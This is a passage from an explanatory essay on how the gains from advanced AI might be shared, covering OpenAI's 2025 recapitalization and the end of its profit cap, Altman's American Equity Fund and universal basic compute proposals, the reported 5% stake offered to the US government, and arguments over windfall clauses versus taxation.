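- On safety and security, the directors may consider only the mission and must ignore shareholders' financial interests.
- A safety committee of the Foundation can halt the release of a model, even one that meets the company's own risk thresholds.
- The committee's chair may not sit on the company's board.

The California Attorney General (2025) put similar terms into a signed agreement with OpenAI. The Foundation's power comes from a special class of shares, Class N. While it holds them, the company needs the Foundation's written approval to change the mission or sell itself. The Foundation must give the attorney general at least 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a change of mission or the loss of its right to appoint directors. A San Francisco court hears any dispute, and the agreement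 ends only if both sides consent in writing.

These terms protect the Foundation's control much more than its income. Neither document limits investors' returns or sets a minimum for the Foundation's percentage of the company. Jennings had set out to protect the mission, the nonprofit's control and its fair treatment in the deal, and hired the investment bank Moelis to help judge the terms. She and Bonta treated the nonprofit's claim to the excess profits as something it could give up for a fair price.

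Even the Foundation's control is not fully protected, because the California agreement lets the Foundation's board decide whether to give up the Class N shares. Seven of the Foundation's eight directors, including Altman, also sat on the company's board when the deal closed, although one of the seven was due to leave the company's board within a year. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the control "is illusory", because the nonprofit had never visibly imposed its values on the business. The nonprofit's board did dismiss Altman in November 2023, but this is weak evidence against Weissman's view, because Altman returned within days after most of the staff threatened to leave.

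### What the Foundation gained and gave up

Under the old structure, the nonprofit would be paid last. It would receive a very large sum if OpenAI became worth far more than it owed its investors, and perhaps nothing otherwise. Its new shares have some value whatever the company is worth, but they entitle it to only about a quarter of the company's value.

The comparison depends on how much the investors and employees could have claimed before reaching their caps. The table uses two illustrative totals, $1 trillion and $5 trillion. It assumes that the company's value could be paid out as cash, that the nonprofit got nothing until everyone else had reached their cap, and that the 26% stake is not later diluted.

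| Future value of OpenAI | Nonprofit before, if others can claim $1 trillion | Nonprofit before, if others can claim $5 trillion | Foundation after, with 26% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | $0 | $0 | $260 billion |
| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $5 trillion | $2.6 trillion, plus the warrant |

The warrant would narrow the gap in the second row only a little. If the company were worth $10 trillion, each share would be worth about twice the set price, so a warrant covering 10% of the company would bring in roughly $500 billion.

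The exchange therefore helped the charity if OpenAI becomes an ordinary technology giant and hurt it if OpenAI becomes much larger. If the two outcomes in the table were the only possible ones, the old claim would be worth more on average as long as the chance of the larger outcome was above about 4% (with $1 trillion of capped claims) or 10% (with $5 trillion). In 2019, OpenAI forecast that success would create "orders of magnitude more value" than it owed investors and staff. If it had created even ten times what it owed them, the nonprofit would have received 90% of the value.

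The 20% annual increases weaken this argument considerably. If they applied to every holder, capped claims of $1 trillion in 2025 would grow to about $15 trillion by 2040, the year the warrant falls due. The old nonprofit would then have received nothing from a company worth $10 trillion. In that case, the rule change reported in 2023 had already greatly reduced what the nonprofit stood to gain from the cap, and the recapitalization left it better off.

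### OpenAI's reasons

In *Built to benefit everyone*, OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor (2025), argued that the nonprofit now had "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives." The Foundation planned to spend an initial $25 billion on curing diseases and on protecting society from the risks of AI. The timing matters because a charity that wants to fund defenses against dangerous AI can do little with money that arrives after the danger.

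The other reason was the need for capital. In his *Statement on OpenAI's Nonprofit and PBC*, issued before the deal closed, Taylor said the change would let the company raise what its mission required. Stock exchanges need interchangeable shares, but capped stakes are awkward to trade because two investors in the same company can have different limits, and one may be much closer to theirs.

OpenAI raised far more after it removed the cap. A funding round in March 2026 drew $122 billion in commitments, according to EconoTimes' *Financial Times Reports OpenAI Seeks $20 Billion at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026). But OpenAI's valuation had also grown about a hundredfold under the cap, if it started near $3 billion. That growth does not prove that OpenAI could have kept the cap, because some later investors may have invested expecting it to be removed. Still, new investors had less to gain from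 its removal than the first ones did, unless OpenAI had capped their returns at much lower multiples.

### The objections and Musk's lawsuit

In April 2025, former OpenAI employees, law professors and AI researchers signed an open letter, *Not For Private Gain*, asking the two attorneys general to stop the original plan. Their main concern was the nonprofit's loss of control, but they also listed the profit cap as a safeguard at risk. A coalition of California charities, including the San Francisco Foundation, pressed Bonta to protect the nonprofit's assets for the public. OpenAI later decided to keep the nonprofit in control, which partly met the letter's demand but did not preserve the cap.

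In *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, the AI commentator Zvi argued that the nonprofit got too little in the final deal. Zvi wrote that it had held most of the profit interests in a company worth well over $500 billion and ended up with 26%. Zvi compared the deal to a mugging in which the victim talks the mugger down to half the money, but conceded that the 26% stake was worth substantially more than $130 billion. The complaint is strongest for readers who expect AGI to make OpenAI enormously valuable, as OpenAI itself has predicted.

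Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and now runs a competing AI company, fought the change partly by bidding for the nonprofit's assets. In February 2025 a group he led offered about $97.4 billion, in a letter from the lawyer Marc Toberoff (2025). The bid gave the public a figure to compare with what the charity accepted, although a rival's bid is a poor guide to fair value. The Foundation's stake was worth more than the bid, but OpenAI's valuation had risen in the meantime.

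Musk was also suing OpenAI, alleging that its leaders had betrayed the charity and enriched themselves. OpenAI (2025) replied in its April counterclaims that Musk had left after failing to get control of OpenAI or merge it into Tesla, and had never come close to giving the $1 billion he pledged. In a letter to Bonta the next month, OpenAI (2025) accused its most powerful detractors of spreading "a false narrative" for commercial gain. Musk's interest as a competitor is a good reason to doubt his motives, but it does not rebut the objections from the charities and former employees.

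At the trial, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that his holding was worth almost $30 billion, as reported in Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Lawyer Pushes OpenAI’s Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026). Musk's lawyer asked why Brockman had not donated most of it to the Foundation, and read out a line from Brockman's 2017 journal: "Financially, what will take me to $1B?"

In May 2026 the jury rejected the suit, in which Musk had sought $150 billion (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The verdict left the new structure in place. It has little bearing on the cap itself, because Musk had left the board a year before OpenAI introduced the cap and based his claims largely on the company's founding commitments.

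### The Foundation and the company in late 2026

By its first tax filing after the exchange, the Foundation had become the largest charity in the United States by assets. At the end of 2025 it held about $140.2 billion in OpenAI stock and rights to another $26.8 billion in shares. It gave away about $41 million that year, or roughly $1 for every $4,000 it owned. Over eight months of 2026 it approved $1 billion in grants and paid out several hundred million, according to *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

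Even $1 billion is well under 1% of the OpenAI Foundation's assets. American private foundations generally have to distribute about 5% of their assets a year, which would be more than $8 billion for the OpenAI Foundation, but it is not legally a private foundation. Nearly all its wealth is in shares of a company that is not publicly traded, so it cannot easily sell them to fund grants.

New stock sales dilute the Foundation's stake. CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* put the company's value at $852 billion in June 2026. If the $122 billion from the March round bought shares at that valuation, the new investors got about 14% of the company and the Foundation's 26% shrank to about 22%. That smaller stake would still be worth about $190 billion, well above the original $130 billion, but the Foundation would get a smaller share of any later windfall.

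OpenAI has not yet listed its shares. It filed confidentially for a stock market listing in June 2026 but had not settled the timing (Wehner, 2026, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*). By December it was aiming for the first half of 2027. It was also struggling to raise $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, after first seeking $30 billion at $1.4 trillion or more (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk*). Its rival Anthropic had raised more than $100 billion in a stock market debut the month before. A company competing for that much money is unlikely to bring back a profit cap, and once members of the public have bought uncapped shares, they will also have reason to resist one.

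### Who could have refused

The cap lasted from March 2019 to October 2025. OpenAI was able to remove it by agreement because almost everyone who had to agree stood to gain. Investors and employees exchanged a limited claim on profits for an unlimited one. The nonprofit was supposed to hold the right to any profits above the cap for the rest of humanity, who had no vote. It gave up that right, but most of the people deciding on its behalf also helped run the company.

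Like a windfall clause, the cap cost little while enormous profits looked remote. By 2025 it limited how much more the earliest investors could gain. OpenAI also needed a great deal of new capital that year, so the timing doesn't prove that it removed the cap to satisfy those investors. The two pressures are hard to separate in practice, because any AI company large enough to reach a profit cap will probably also be raising huge sums and have investors who want the cap gone.

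Outsiders with legal rights did better. Jennings and Bonta could have gone to court, and OpenAI gave up its plan to end the nonprofit's control. Microsoft's contracts restricted how OpenAI could raise capital. To get those restrictions lifted, OpenAI agreed to a deal that gave Microsoft its 27% stake and access to OpenAI's technology through 2032, though Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply cloud computing. A government that held shares, as OpenAI has since proposed, would also have something to bargain with.

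Under a windfall clause, likewise, a distributor with its own leadership could refuse to release a firm from its promise, or at least demand a high price. A distributor whose board the firm had picked would be in much the same position as OpenAI's nonprofit. The removal of the cap doesn't show whether a court would enforce such a contract against an unwilling firm, because OpenAI renegotiated its promise and no court had to decide whether it had broken it.

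California's agreement with OpenAI is the closest thing so far to a contract with an independent guardian, but it is little more than a year old and protects control of the company rather than profits. If a future Foundation board decided to give up its power to appoint the company's directors, the attorney general would get 21 days' notice and could try to stop it.

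## Founders' plans for equity funds and shares of computing power

In March 2021, while running a company that capped its investors' returns, Altman proposed "a floor for everyone in exchange for a ceiling for no one." *Moore's Law for Everything* (Altman, 2021) described an American Equity Fund with two sources of money. Companies above a certain valuation would pay 2.5% of their market value every year, in shares. All private landowners would pay 2.5% of the value of their land, in dollars. Every citizen over 18 would get a yearly payment in dollars and company shares, to use however they liked. O'Keefe, the lead author of the windfall clause report, was among those who read drafts of the essay.

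Altman thought that taxing income had not worked well against inequality and would work much worse once AI produced most basic goods and people's jobs created little economic value. He preferred a tax on share value to one on profits because companies can disguise profits, defer them or move them abroad. Investors usually count assets such as new data centers when they price shares, so the tax would still collect something from a company that reported no profit. Altman also expected people who owned part of every large company to want the whole economy to do well.

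A tax on market value has its own loopholes. At a rate of 2.5%, a company worth $100 billion would owe $2.5 billion. If it first paid $20 billion to its shareholders, it would be worth about $80 billion and owe about $2 billion. Altman considered this incentive to pay out money instead of investing it a larger problem than companies moving abroad. To cover companies that did move, he suggested taxing any firm that earned enough of its revenue in America. Private companies with more than $1 billion in revenue could let the tax accumulate for a few years until they went public.

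### The estimate of $13,500 a year

Altman started from about $50 trillion of American companies and $30 trillion of private land. He assumed that both would double in value in ten years and that a 2.5% tax would lower their value by 15%, leaving $136 trillion to tax. The tax would then raise $3.4 trillion, or about $13,600 for each of 250 million adults (Altman gave $13,500). Roughly $8,500 of the $13,600 would come from companies and $5,100 from land.

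The 15% drop looks too small. A plot of land that costs $100,000 and earns its owner $5,000 a year returns 5%. Under the levy, a buyer who still wants 5% will pay only about $66,700, a third less. The levy then takes about $1,700 of the $5,000, and the remaining $3,300 is 5% of the lower price. Share prices would fall for the same reason, since buyers would expect dilution every year. If companies and land both lost a third of their value, the payment would be about $10,700.

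The timing is also a problem. Altman said people would get $13,500 even if AI did not speed up growth. But to soften the shock, he wanted the full 2.5% rate to apply only after the economy had grown by 50%, and he noted that the last 50% rise before 2020 took 13 years. At that pace, the full rate would start only after the year for which he estimated the payment.

Even so, $10,000 a year for every adult is far more than any AI company has since offered. The plan would raise that much by taxing the whole economy, not only AI companies.

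### How fast the levy would dilute private owners

Altman thought companies would find it easiest to pay by issuing new shares. If the new shares made up 2.5% of the total each year, each existing holder's stake would shrink to 97.5% of its previous size every year. If the fund never sold or gave away a share, private holders would own 0.975^n of each company after n years.

| Years of the levy | Private holders | Fund, if it keeps every share |
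|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.5% | 2.5% |
| 10 | 77.6% | 22.4% |
| 20 | 60.3% | 39.7% |
| 28 | 49.2% | 50.8% |
| 50 | 28.2% | 71.8% |

If the new shares carried votes, which Altman didn't specify, a founder who began with 60% of the votes would lose their majority in the eighth year.

Private owners could become much richer while this happened. If a company's value grows by 7% a year, an investor's diluted stake still grows by about 4.3% a year. After 28 years, private holders together own less than half the company, but their shares are worth more than three times what they were at the start. Altman similarly wrote that the tax on companies must be much smaller than their average growth rate. If a company's value stayed flat, its owners' shares would lose a fifth of their value in under ten years.

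A public fund that kept its shares would gain majority stakes in large American companies within a generation, without a one-time seizure. Altman's plan has the same levy but wouldn't lead to majority public ownership, because its fund would give the shares away.

### Spreading the shares or pooling them

Dividing the 2.5% among 250 million adults would give each of them one ten-billionth of each company per year. In a company worth $1 trillion, that is $100 of stock. After ten years the public might hold 22% of the company, as much as the fund in the table, but the votes would belong to 250 million people with no practical way of acting together. A single fund with 22% would usually be the largest shareholder, and directors would have to listen to it.

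Recipients could also sell their shares. Altman wanted the law to stop people from selling future payments or borrowing against them, since otherwise a lender could buy up a poor person's income for life, but he proposed no such ban for shares they already held. If recipients sold 80% of the shares they received each year to wealthier investors, the public would hold about 4.5% of each company after ten years. The sellers would have the money, which may be what they needed most, but the ownership would have moved back to people who already had capital.

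Russia tried something similar in the early 1990s, when it gave every citizen a voucher to exchange for shares in state companies. Many people needed cash and sold their vouchers cheaply, and a small number of buyers gained control of valuable firms. An American payment would improve on a single handout because it would arrive every year, giving people who sold in a bad year another chance. Families who are always short of money would still sell each time.

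Altman's plan spreads private ownership among more people. Each shareholder owns a few shares, which they may sell or leave to their children. Under pooled ownership, one body holds the shares for everyone and can vote them as a block. Nobody can sell their part, and people born later benefit on the same terms.

Some people will count that last feature against pooling. A government with 40% of the votes in every large company could reward friendly managers, and the next government could reverse everything it did. Neither could control shares held in personal accounts. Altman worried instead that voters would keep awarding themselves larger payments, and he suggested a constitutional amendment to fix the allowed range of the tax. Such an amendment would protect companies from a higher tax and, if it set a minimum, protect citizens from repeal. It would also stop a later majority from using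 the tax to move toward public ownership faster.

### Universal basic compute

On the *All-In* podcast in May 2024, Altman suggested universal basic compute as a possible replacement for universal basic income. In his example, people would get a share of the computing power of GPT-7, a model that did not exist, and could use it, resell it or donate it to a cause such as cancer research.

He was thinking aloud and gave no size, legal form or source of funds. The size is hard to settle because the price of AI capacity can fall sharply. AI companies mostly sell capacity by the token, a piece of text a little shorter than a word. If everyone received a billion tokens a year and a million tokens sold for $1, each person's allotment would be worth $1,000. If the price then fell by 90%, as prices for AI of a given quality have repeatedly done, the allotment would still do the same work but sell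 for only $100. Anyone who planned to live on the proceeds would lose most of that income. Giving each person a fixed fraction of all capacity would solve part of this problem, because the allotment would grow as companies built more data centers.

Compute would have a clear advantage over cash if AI did most of the world's work and chips were scarce, because the price of AI labor might then rise much faster than a cash benefit set by a legislature. A person with a share of compute could still use it, somewhat as a family with a plot of land can still eat when food is expensive. The share would also help people with ideas but no savings, such as a student who wants to run a large experiment.

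Most people, however, would have little use for a billion tokens and would sell them. The buyers would mainly be businesses, which could also buy directly from the AI company, so the price of everyone's allotment would fall if the company built more capacity or gave its business customers a discount. The company would also decide how good the model was, how fast it ran, what people could ask it to do and whether to retire it. Holders who disliked any of this would have no vote, because a right to use the company's data centers would not make them shareholders.

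The main objection to giving people shares of computing power is that it ties them to the supplier. Mining companies once paid workers in scrip, private money that only the company store accepted, and the store set the prices. Compute that runs only on one company's machines would have some of the same faults. The right to resell it partly answers the objection, since scrip was hard to exchange for cash except at a steep loss, but how much that right helps depends on the resale market.

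A better answer would be to let people choose the supplier. The allotment could be for time on a standard chip in any participating data center, where the holder could run a model with downloadable weights instead of a company's own product. Suppliers would then have to compete for holders, though the price would still depend on how many suppliers there were.

Someone would also have to pay for the capacity. If a government bought $1,000 of compute a year for each American, AI companies would receive about $340 billion a year in guaranteed sales. If companies had to donate the compute, it would cost them less than the market price, especially if the chips would otherwise sit idle, and they would gain hundreds of millions of regular users. Either way, AI companies would fare better than under a cash tax of the same size. If a legislature ended the program, the capacity would return to whoever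 owned the data centers.

Compute and equity would also be valuable under different conditions. If fierce competition eliminated AI companies' profits, their shares would be worth little, but AI would be cheap enough that nobody needed an allotment of compute. If one company dominated, its shares would be extremely valuable, while people who held compute instead would depend on the company's terms.

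### From basic income to a public wealth fund

Altman announced a large study of basic income in 2016. The study gave 1,000 people on low incomes $1,000 a month for three years and compared them with 2,000 people who got $50 a month. The first results came out in 2024. Recipients spent more on basic needs and worked about 1.3 hours a week less than the comparison group.

By 2026 he was speaking of "collective ownership" in place of basic income. The change is smaller than it sounds, because he had already written in 2021 that the best way to improve capitalism was to let everyone benefit from it "directly as an equity owner". The proposed owner had changed, since the new plan involved a fund that might hold shares on everyone's behalf instead of distributing them.

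OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund on April 6 in *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age*, a 13-page paper. The fund would give every American a direct stake in growth from AI. AI companies would provide part of the starting money, and a national manager would invest it for the long term in AI firms and other businesses. The paper also proposed shifting taxes from wages toward corporate income, capital gains and automated labor. Its other ideas included dividends paid directly to citizens, safety nets that would start automatically and a four-day week, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund* (2026), which also reported that Altman had called the paper a starting point.

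Some of the proposals would help OpenAI. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026), the company asked for faster construction of the electric grid, which its data centers need. The paper is therefore partly a request, and although that doesn't make the wealth fund insincere, it is reasonable to ask which proposals OpenAI would lobby for hardest. By June 9, OpenAI had received more than 400 responses and had stopped taking new ones.

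The 2026 paper left the important numbers open, including how much AI companies would contribute. In 2021 Altman had proposed a law binding every large company, and had named a tax rate, a tax base and a payment per adult. The 2026 paper was more cautious on all of these points, although OpenAI's valuation had grown enormously since then and the company had much more to contribute.

### The offer of 5%

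In July, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the US government 5% of the company. Altman wanted every leading American AI lab to give the same share to a fund modeled on the one that pays Alaskans a yearly dividend from oil wealth, as described in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company*. He argued in the talks that a financial interest in OpenAI was the best way to give the public some of the gains from AI, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has reportedly offered Washington a 5% stake worth $42.6bn* (2026).

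The idea was more than a year old by then. Altman had pitched it to Trump in 2025, according to a NOTUS report repeated in The Next Web's *US officials have discussed taking government stakes in AI companies*. An earlier version proposed stakes of 1% to 5%, which the companies would donate so that taxpayers paid nothing, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government*.

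At OpenAI's March valuation of $852 billion, 5% of the company is worth $42.6 billion. Divided among about 342 million Americans, that would be a one-time payment of about $125 each. If the fund kept the shares and paid out 5% of their value every year, each person would get about $6 a year.

The table also values the stake based on the $1.25 trillion valuation that OpenAI was seeking in December, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). The last row shows a fund with 5% of OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX, using the companies' values from Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Joins a Massive AI IPO Pipeline Now Worth $3.6 Trillion* (2026). SpaceX now owns Musk's AI company, xAI, but most of SpaceX's value may have little to do with AI.

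| What the fund holds | Value | Per person, once | Per person per year, at a 5% payout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of OpenAI at $852 billion | $42.6 billion | $125 | $6 |
| 5% of OpenAI at $1.25 trillion | $62.5 billion | $183 | $9 |
| 5% of OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX, mid-2026 | $181 billion | $529 | $26 |

None of these sums would replace a wage. For a 5% stake to pay every American $1,000 a year, the companies would have to be worth about $137 trillion, more than twice what Altman gave as the value of all American companies in 2021. Supporters can answer that the stake is meant as insurance, since if AI companies never become that valuable, they probably won't have taken over most of the economy, and people will still have their wages. That is reasonable, but people could lose their jobs well before the fund paid them anything substantial, and the gains might go to companies that had never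 contributed to it.

The offer also looks small beside Altman's earlier plan, the American Equity Fund, whose levy would have taken 4.9% of OpenAI over two years. The reported offer is a single gift, and later sales of stock would dilute it unless the government negotiated some protection.

Part of the gift would come from a charity, the OpenAI Foundation. If OpenAI created new shares for the government, every existing holder's percentage would fall by a twentieth. At the March valuation, the Foundation's stake of about 22% would lose roughly $9 billion, and that value would serve a national purpose instead of the Foundation's global one.

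The offer would preserve private ownership in the sense that a 5% stake would give the public almost no control over OpenAI. Even if the shares carried votes, the Foundation alone would still appoint the company's directors.

It was also unclear who would hold the shares, since "collective ownership" could describe either individual holdings or a pooled fund. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) mentioned the possibility of putting them in Trump accounts, the tax-favored investment accounts for children that Congress created in 2025. Individuals would then own the shares, as they would have under the American Equity Fund, but most adults would get none. A fund like Alaska's would hold the shares in common.

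### What other founders and politicians have said

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has leaned toward taxation. In 2025 he suggested that perhaps 3% of the revenue from each use of an AI model could go to the government for redistribution. Anthropic has since supported what it calls "universal pre-distributive capital accounts", investment accounts that would go first to people whose jobs are exposed to AI, as Axios noted. The company thus favors wider ownership of capital in principle, but it was "sitting it out" during discussions of government equity stakes in June, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026).

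Musk predicts a "universal high income", with robots and AI making goods so plentiful that everyone can have what they want and work becomes optional. He has said much less about who would own the robots, or why the owners would share the robots' output. Ownership might not matter if prices fell far enough. But land would stay scarce however many robots there were, which is partly why Altman had proposed taxing it.

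Khosla's plan is the broadest. In October 2025 he floated the idea of the government taking 10% of every public company and holding the shares in a national pool for the people. Using Altman's figure of $50 trillion for American companies, the pool would be worth about $5 trillion, more than a hundred times the OpenAI stake. A 5% payout would give each American about $730 a year. The government wouldn't have to guess which companies will profit from AI, and a hospital chain or retailer that cuts staff by using AI would contribute along with the company that built the model.

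Trump welcomed the idea of public stakes when reporters asked him about it on June 5. "You make them a partnership in this revolution," he said of the American people, naming OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI as possible partners (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). Later that month he said a stake would make Americans rich (Hale, 2026, *'It would make 'em rich'*). The OpenAI offer was worth $125 a person, too little to do that. Senator Bernie Sanders also wanted a public stake, but a far larger, compulsory one.

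At the AI summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance questioned the forecast behind all these plans. He rejected the view that AI would inevitably automate away people's jobs, promised policies to make workers more productive, and warned that too much regulation could kill the industry. If he is right about jobs, wages will spread much of the gain from AI, and a fund will matter less.

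### Whether the offer buys lighter regulation

OpenAI made its offer to the US government while that government was deciding when the company could release its products. The government had delayed GPT-5.6 days before the Financial Times story. Altman had called the release process less than "optimal" and had spent weeks urging Congress to pay for AI testing instead of requiring approval for new models. The *FT* (2026) described the stake as an attempt "to clear political obstacles". An investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that the offer looked more like a "political move" than a real benefit for the public, and other investors thought it looked like a publicity stunt.

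A government that owned shares in an AI company would lose money when it held back one of the company's models. If a delay cut OpenAI's value by 10%, a 5% stake would lose about $4.3 billion. That is less than a thousandth of what the federal government spends in a year, and it would hardly sway a regulator who took safety seriously. The political pressure on a president who had promised to make people rich could be much stronger, particularly if the shares were held in millions of personal accounts and parents could see the balance fall after each decision.

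The stake could also distort competition. David Sherman, a strategist at the cloud company io.net, told Axios that it would amount to a government "stamp of approval" for one AI company. If every large lab joined, the government would no longer favor one of them over the others, but it would still profit when they kept out new rivals.

Altman had pitched the stake in 2025, long before the dispute over GPT-5.6, so the timing is weaker evidence than it looks. The stake he had wanted for a year may just have become more useful. In public he has presented the stake and the dispute as separate issues. He wrote in the Financial Times that week that labs develop the technology but "citizens and their elected representatives must make the rules", and he proposed an international forum, led by the United States, to set standards for AI. OpenAI's stated reason for the stake is still that the public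 should share in its success.

That answer would be more convincing if companies had no say over the terms. Under the American Equity Fund, Congress would have set one rate for all large companies, and none could have bargained over it. A company offering a donation can bargain, because it can withdraw the offer until both sides sign. Kevin Bankston, an AI governance adviser quoted by Axios, called for a tax instead ("JUST. TAX. THEM.").

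A tax could raise the same money. The federal government already takes 21% of corporate profits, and 5% of what is left equals about 4% of profits before tax. Raising the rate on AI companies to 25% would therefore bring in as much as the stake would if the companies paid all their profits to shareholders. But shares are valuable before a company makes any profit, the public keeps them if a later Congress cuts taxes, and they gain from growth that an accountant can hide from the tax office. These advantages support a share levy like the one Altman proposed in 2021, but they don't justify letting the company choose the amount.

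### Whether it prepares a bailout

Some also suspect that a government with shares in OpenAI would rescue it if it ran out of money, a suspicion that predates the offer. In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said that a federal "backstop" could help the company borrow for chips, then withdrew the word after an outcry. Altman then wrote that OpenAI did not have or want government guarantees for its data centers, and that taxpayers should not rescue companies that made bad decisions. Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks, also ruled out a federal bailout.

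Unlike a guarantee, a donated stake would leave the government owing nothing if the shares became worthless, and OpenAI would get no money for them. Avoiding a $42.6 billion loss would also be a poor financial reason to take on the debts of a company that had committed to spending about $1.4 trillion on computing power. But governments also rescue companies for political reasons. If a fund had promised every family a dividend, OpenAI's failure would be a matter of public concern, and officials who had praised the partnership would find it harder to let the company fail.

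OpenAI's trouble raising money in late 2026 makes the worry somewhat more plausible, but nothing in the reports of the offer suggests that the company asked for a rescue in exchange. A law creating the fund could bar the government from lending to companies whose shares it held, though a later Congress could change it in a crisis.

### Where the talks stood

The talks were still at an early stage in July 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government* (2026), which cited the Financial Times. Someone familiar with the matter told Axios they were "very preliminary". The companies and the government had announced no agreement, and it was unclear whether the other labs would give up a similar stake. A deal would probably need an act of Congress, and no one had yet introduced a bill on OpenAI's terms.

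## The case for sharing gains without changing who owns the firms

Some people who want to share the gains of AI also want private investors to keep the companies. Others, including O'Keefe and colleagues, take no position on ownership. They say they "largely avoid discussing who ought to control advanced AI", and they allow that a later debate may favor sharing control with everyone. Their premise is only that humanity should share the fruits of a technology that draws on all of human ingenuity. Someone who wanted to nationalize AI companies could also accept that premise.

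By contrast, *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) argues for private ownership itself, at least until superintelligence arrives. The philosopher Philippe Van Parijs has defended capitalism as the best way to pay for a high basic income. These positions can support similar policies today but would lead to different ones if public ownership became a realistic option.

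### Acting before the firms are rich

A promise to share distant profits costs a firm little, because its shareholders heavily discount money due decades from now. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that the public should not discount the benefits so steeply, because a lasting concentration of wealth and power would do about as much harm whenever it began. The promise can therefore be cheap for the firm and valuable to the public. Once a windfall is in sight, the promise is no longer cheap, and the firm has much more money to lobby against a tax.

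They add that a firm might not keep the whole windfall even if it refuses to sign. If AI put millions of people out of work and made a few shareholders immensely rich, governments would come under pressure to tax or seize the profits. A firm that expects this may prefer to give away some of the money voluntarily.

Feasibility was also their main reason for preferring the clause to a "Sovereign Automation Fund", a government or nonprofit body that would buy shares in AI companies. The fund would pay dividends to a large group, perhaps everyone in the world, and give each person votes that they could not sell. O'Keefe and colleagues saw real advantages in a fund that would start work at once, so that companies were used to it before they became rich, and that would give people some control as well as money.

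Buying control of the AI firms would be very expensive, and directors could block the purchase with a "poison pill", which typically lets other shareholders buy discounted new stock once an unwelcome buyer's stake reaches a threshold, often 10–15%. At some companies, including Alphabet, the founders hold special voting shares, so nobody can buy control on the open market. A government could take the shares by law, but in the United States it might have to compensate the owners.

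OpenAI accepted its profit cap when the company was small, which supports the argument for acting early, but the cap's removal shows that an early promise may not last.

It is probably too late for the leading companies to sign a windfall clause cheaply. The 5% stake that OpenAI discussed in 2026 is far less than a fund would need for meaningful control, but it suggests that shares are no longer harder to obtain than a promise about profits. The feasibility argument is now strongest for young companies that have not yet raised much money.

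### A contract compared with a tax

O'Keefe and colleagues concede that taxation has two advantages. Elected governments often have a better claim than a charity to decide how to spend such sums, and a state can do more to make a firm pay.

"The Windfall Clause" first argues that a voluntary commitment is more politically feasible than a tax. A company can choose how much it donates but not its tax rate, and it may give more willingly if it gets credit for generosity. In 2020, the paper argued that governments were unlikely to agree to tax AI profits and distribute the money worldwide, but that discussion of voluntary promises could start immediately.

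The clause would also reach people whom a national tax would miss. Most countries will not be home to a leading AI company and may find it hard to tax a foreign one. The $488 billion that the clause would raise in the 2020 report's main example comes to about $1,400 for each American today, or $49 for each of ten billion people. A legislature that answers to Americans has an obvious reason to divide the money among Americans only. A distributor could instead spend it wherever it did the most good, and could give it to governments if they would spend it better.

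This is the strongest part of the comparison, though it depends on the distributor being as impartial as its designers hope. A tax could also have worldwide reach if governments agreed to share the revenue. In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed on a 15% minimum tax on large multinational companies, which shows that coordination is possible. But the revenue goes to national treasuries, and in 2025 the G7 countries agreed to exempt American companies from the main provisions.

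In a footnote, O'Keefe and colleagues recommend that "a well-designed and broadly legitimate global tax" should replace a signatory's obligation, so that the firm doesn't pay twice, but that a badly designed national tax should not. Since nobody could define the difference in advance, they suggest letting a firm petition an independent international body to decide. The footnote is good evidence that they saw the clause as a stopgap until a good global tax exists. But the petition process would also give a rich signatory a way to contest its payments whenever a government raised taxes.

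Larks, the former equity analyst who criticized the plan to pay in shares, objected that the 2020 report is inconsistent about whether the clause replaces taxation. In places the report says it does not, but elsewhere it suggests to firms that signing will make heavy taxes less likely. O'Keefe replied that the two statements are compatible. A private contract cannot legally stop a government from taxing a firm, but a government may see less need to if the firm is already sharing its profits.

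The reply removes the contradiction but leaves a drawback for anyone who mainly wants AI's owners to have less wealth and power. In the $5 trillion example, a ten-point rise in the tax on the firm's profits would raise $500 billion, about as much as the clause. If signing prevented that tax, the owners would give up no more than they would have otherwise. The money would still go to the world instead of one country's treasury, which could be an enormous gain for poor countries.

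### What private investors contribute

A more direct argument for private ownership is that it gives investors a reason to fund AI. Development takes huge sums long before the profits arrive, and investors supply the money because they may keep the returns. Bostrom sees it as an advantage of private development that governments would not have to find the money themselves.

Investors who risk their own money also have a reason to stop funding a project that is going badly. By contrast, the Hungarian economist János Kornai described how managers of state firms in socialist economies had little reason to control costs because they expected the government to cover their losses, a condition he called the "soft budget constraint". Investors in AI companies do sometimes hold back, as OpenAI found when it tried to raise money in late 2026.

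Taking a share of the profits weakens these incentives. Larks thought the 2020 report had neglected a well-known result by the economists Christophe Chamley and Kenneth Judd, who found in the 1980s that the best long-run tax rate on income from capital is zero. The reasoning depends on compound growth. At 6% a year, $1 grows to $10.29 in 40 years. If a tax takes half of each year's return, it grows to $3.26, so a 50% tax removes 68% of the final amount. People then save and invest less, which makes the whole economy poorer, including workers who own no capital.

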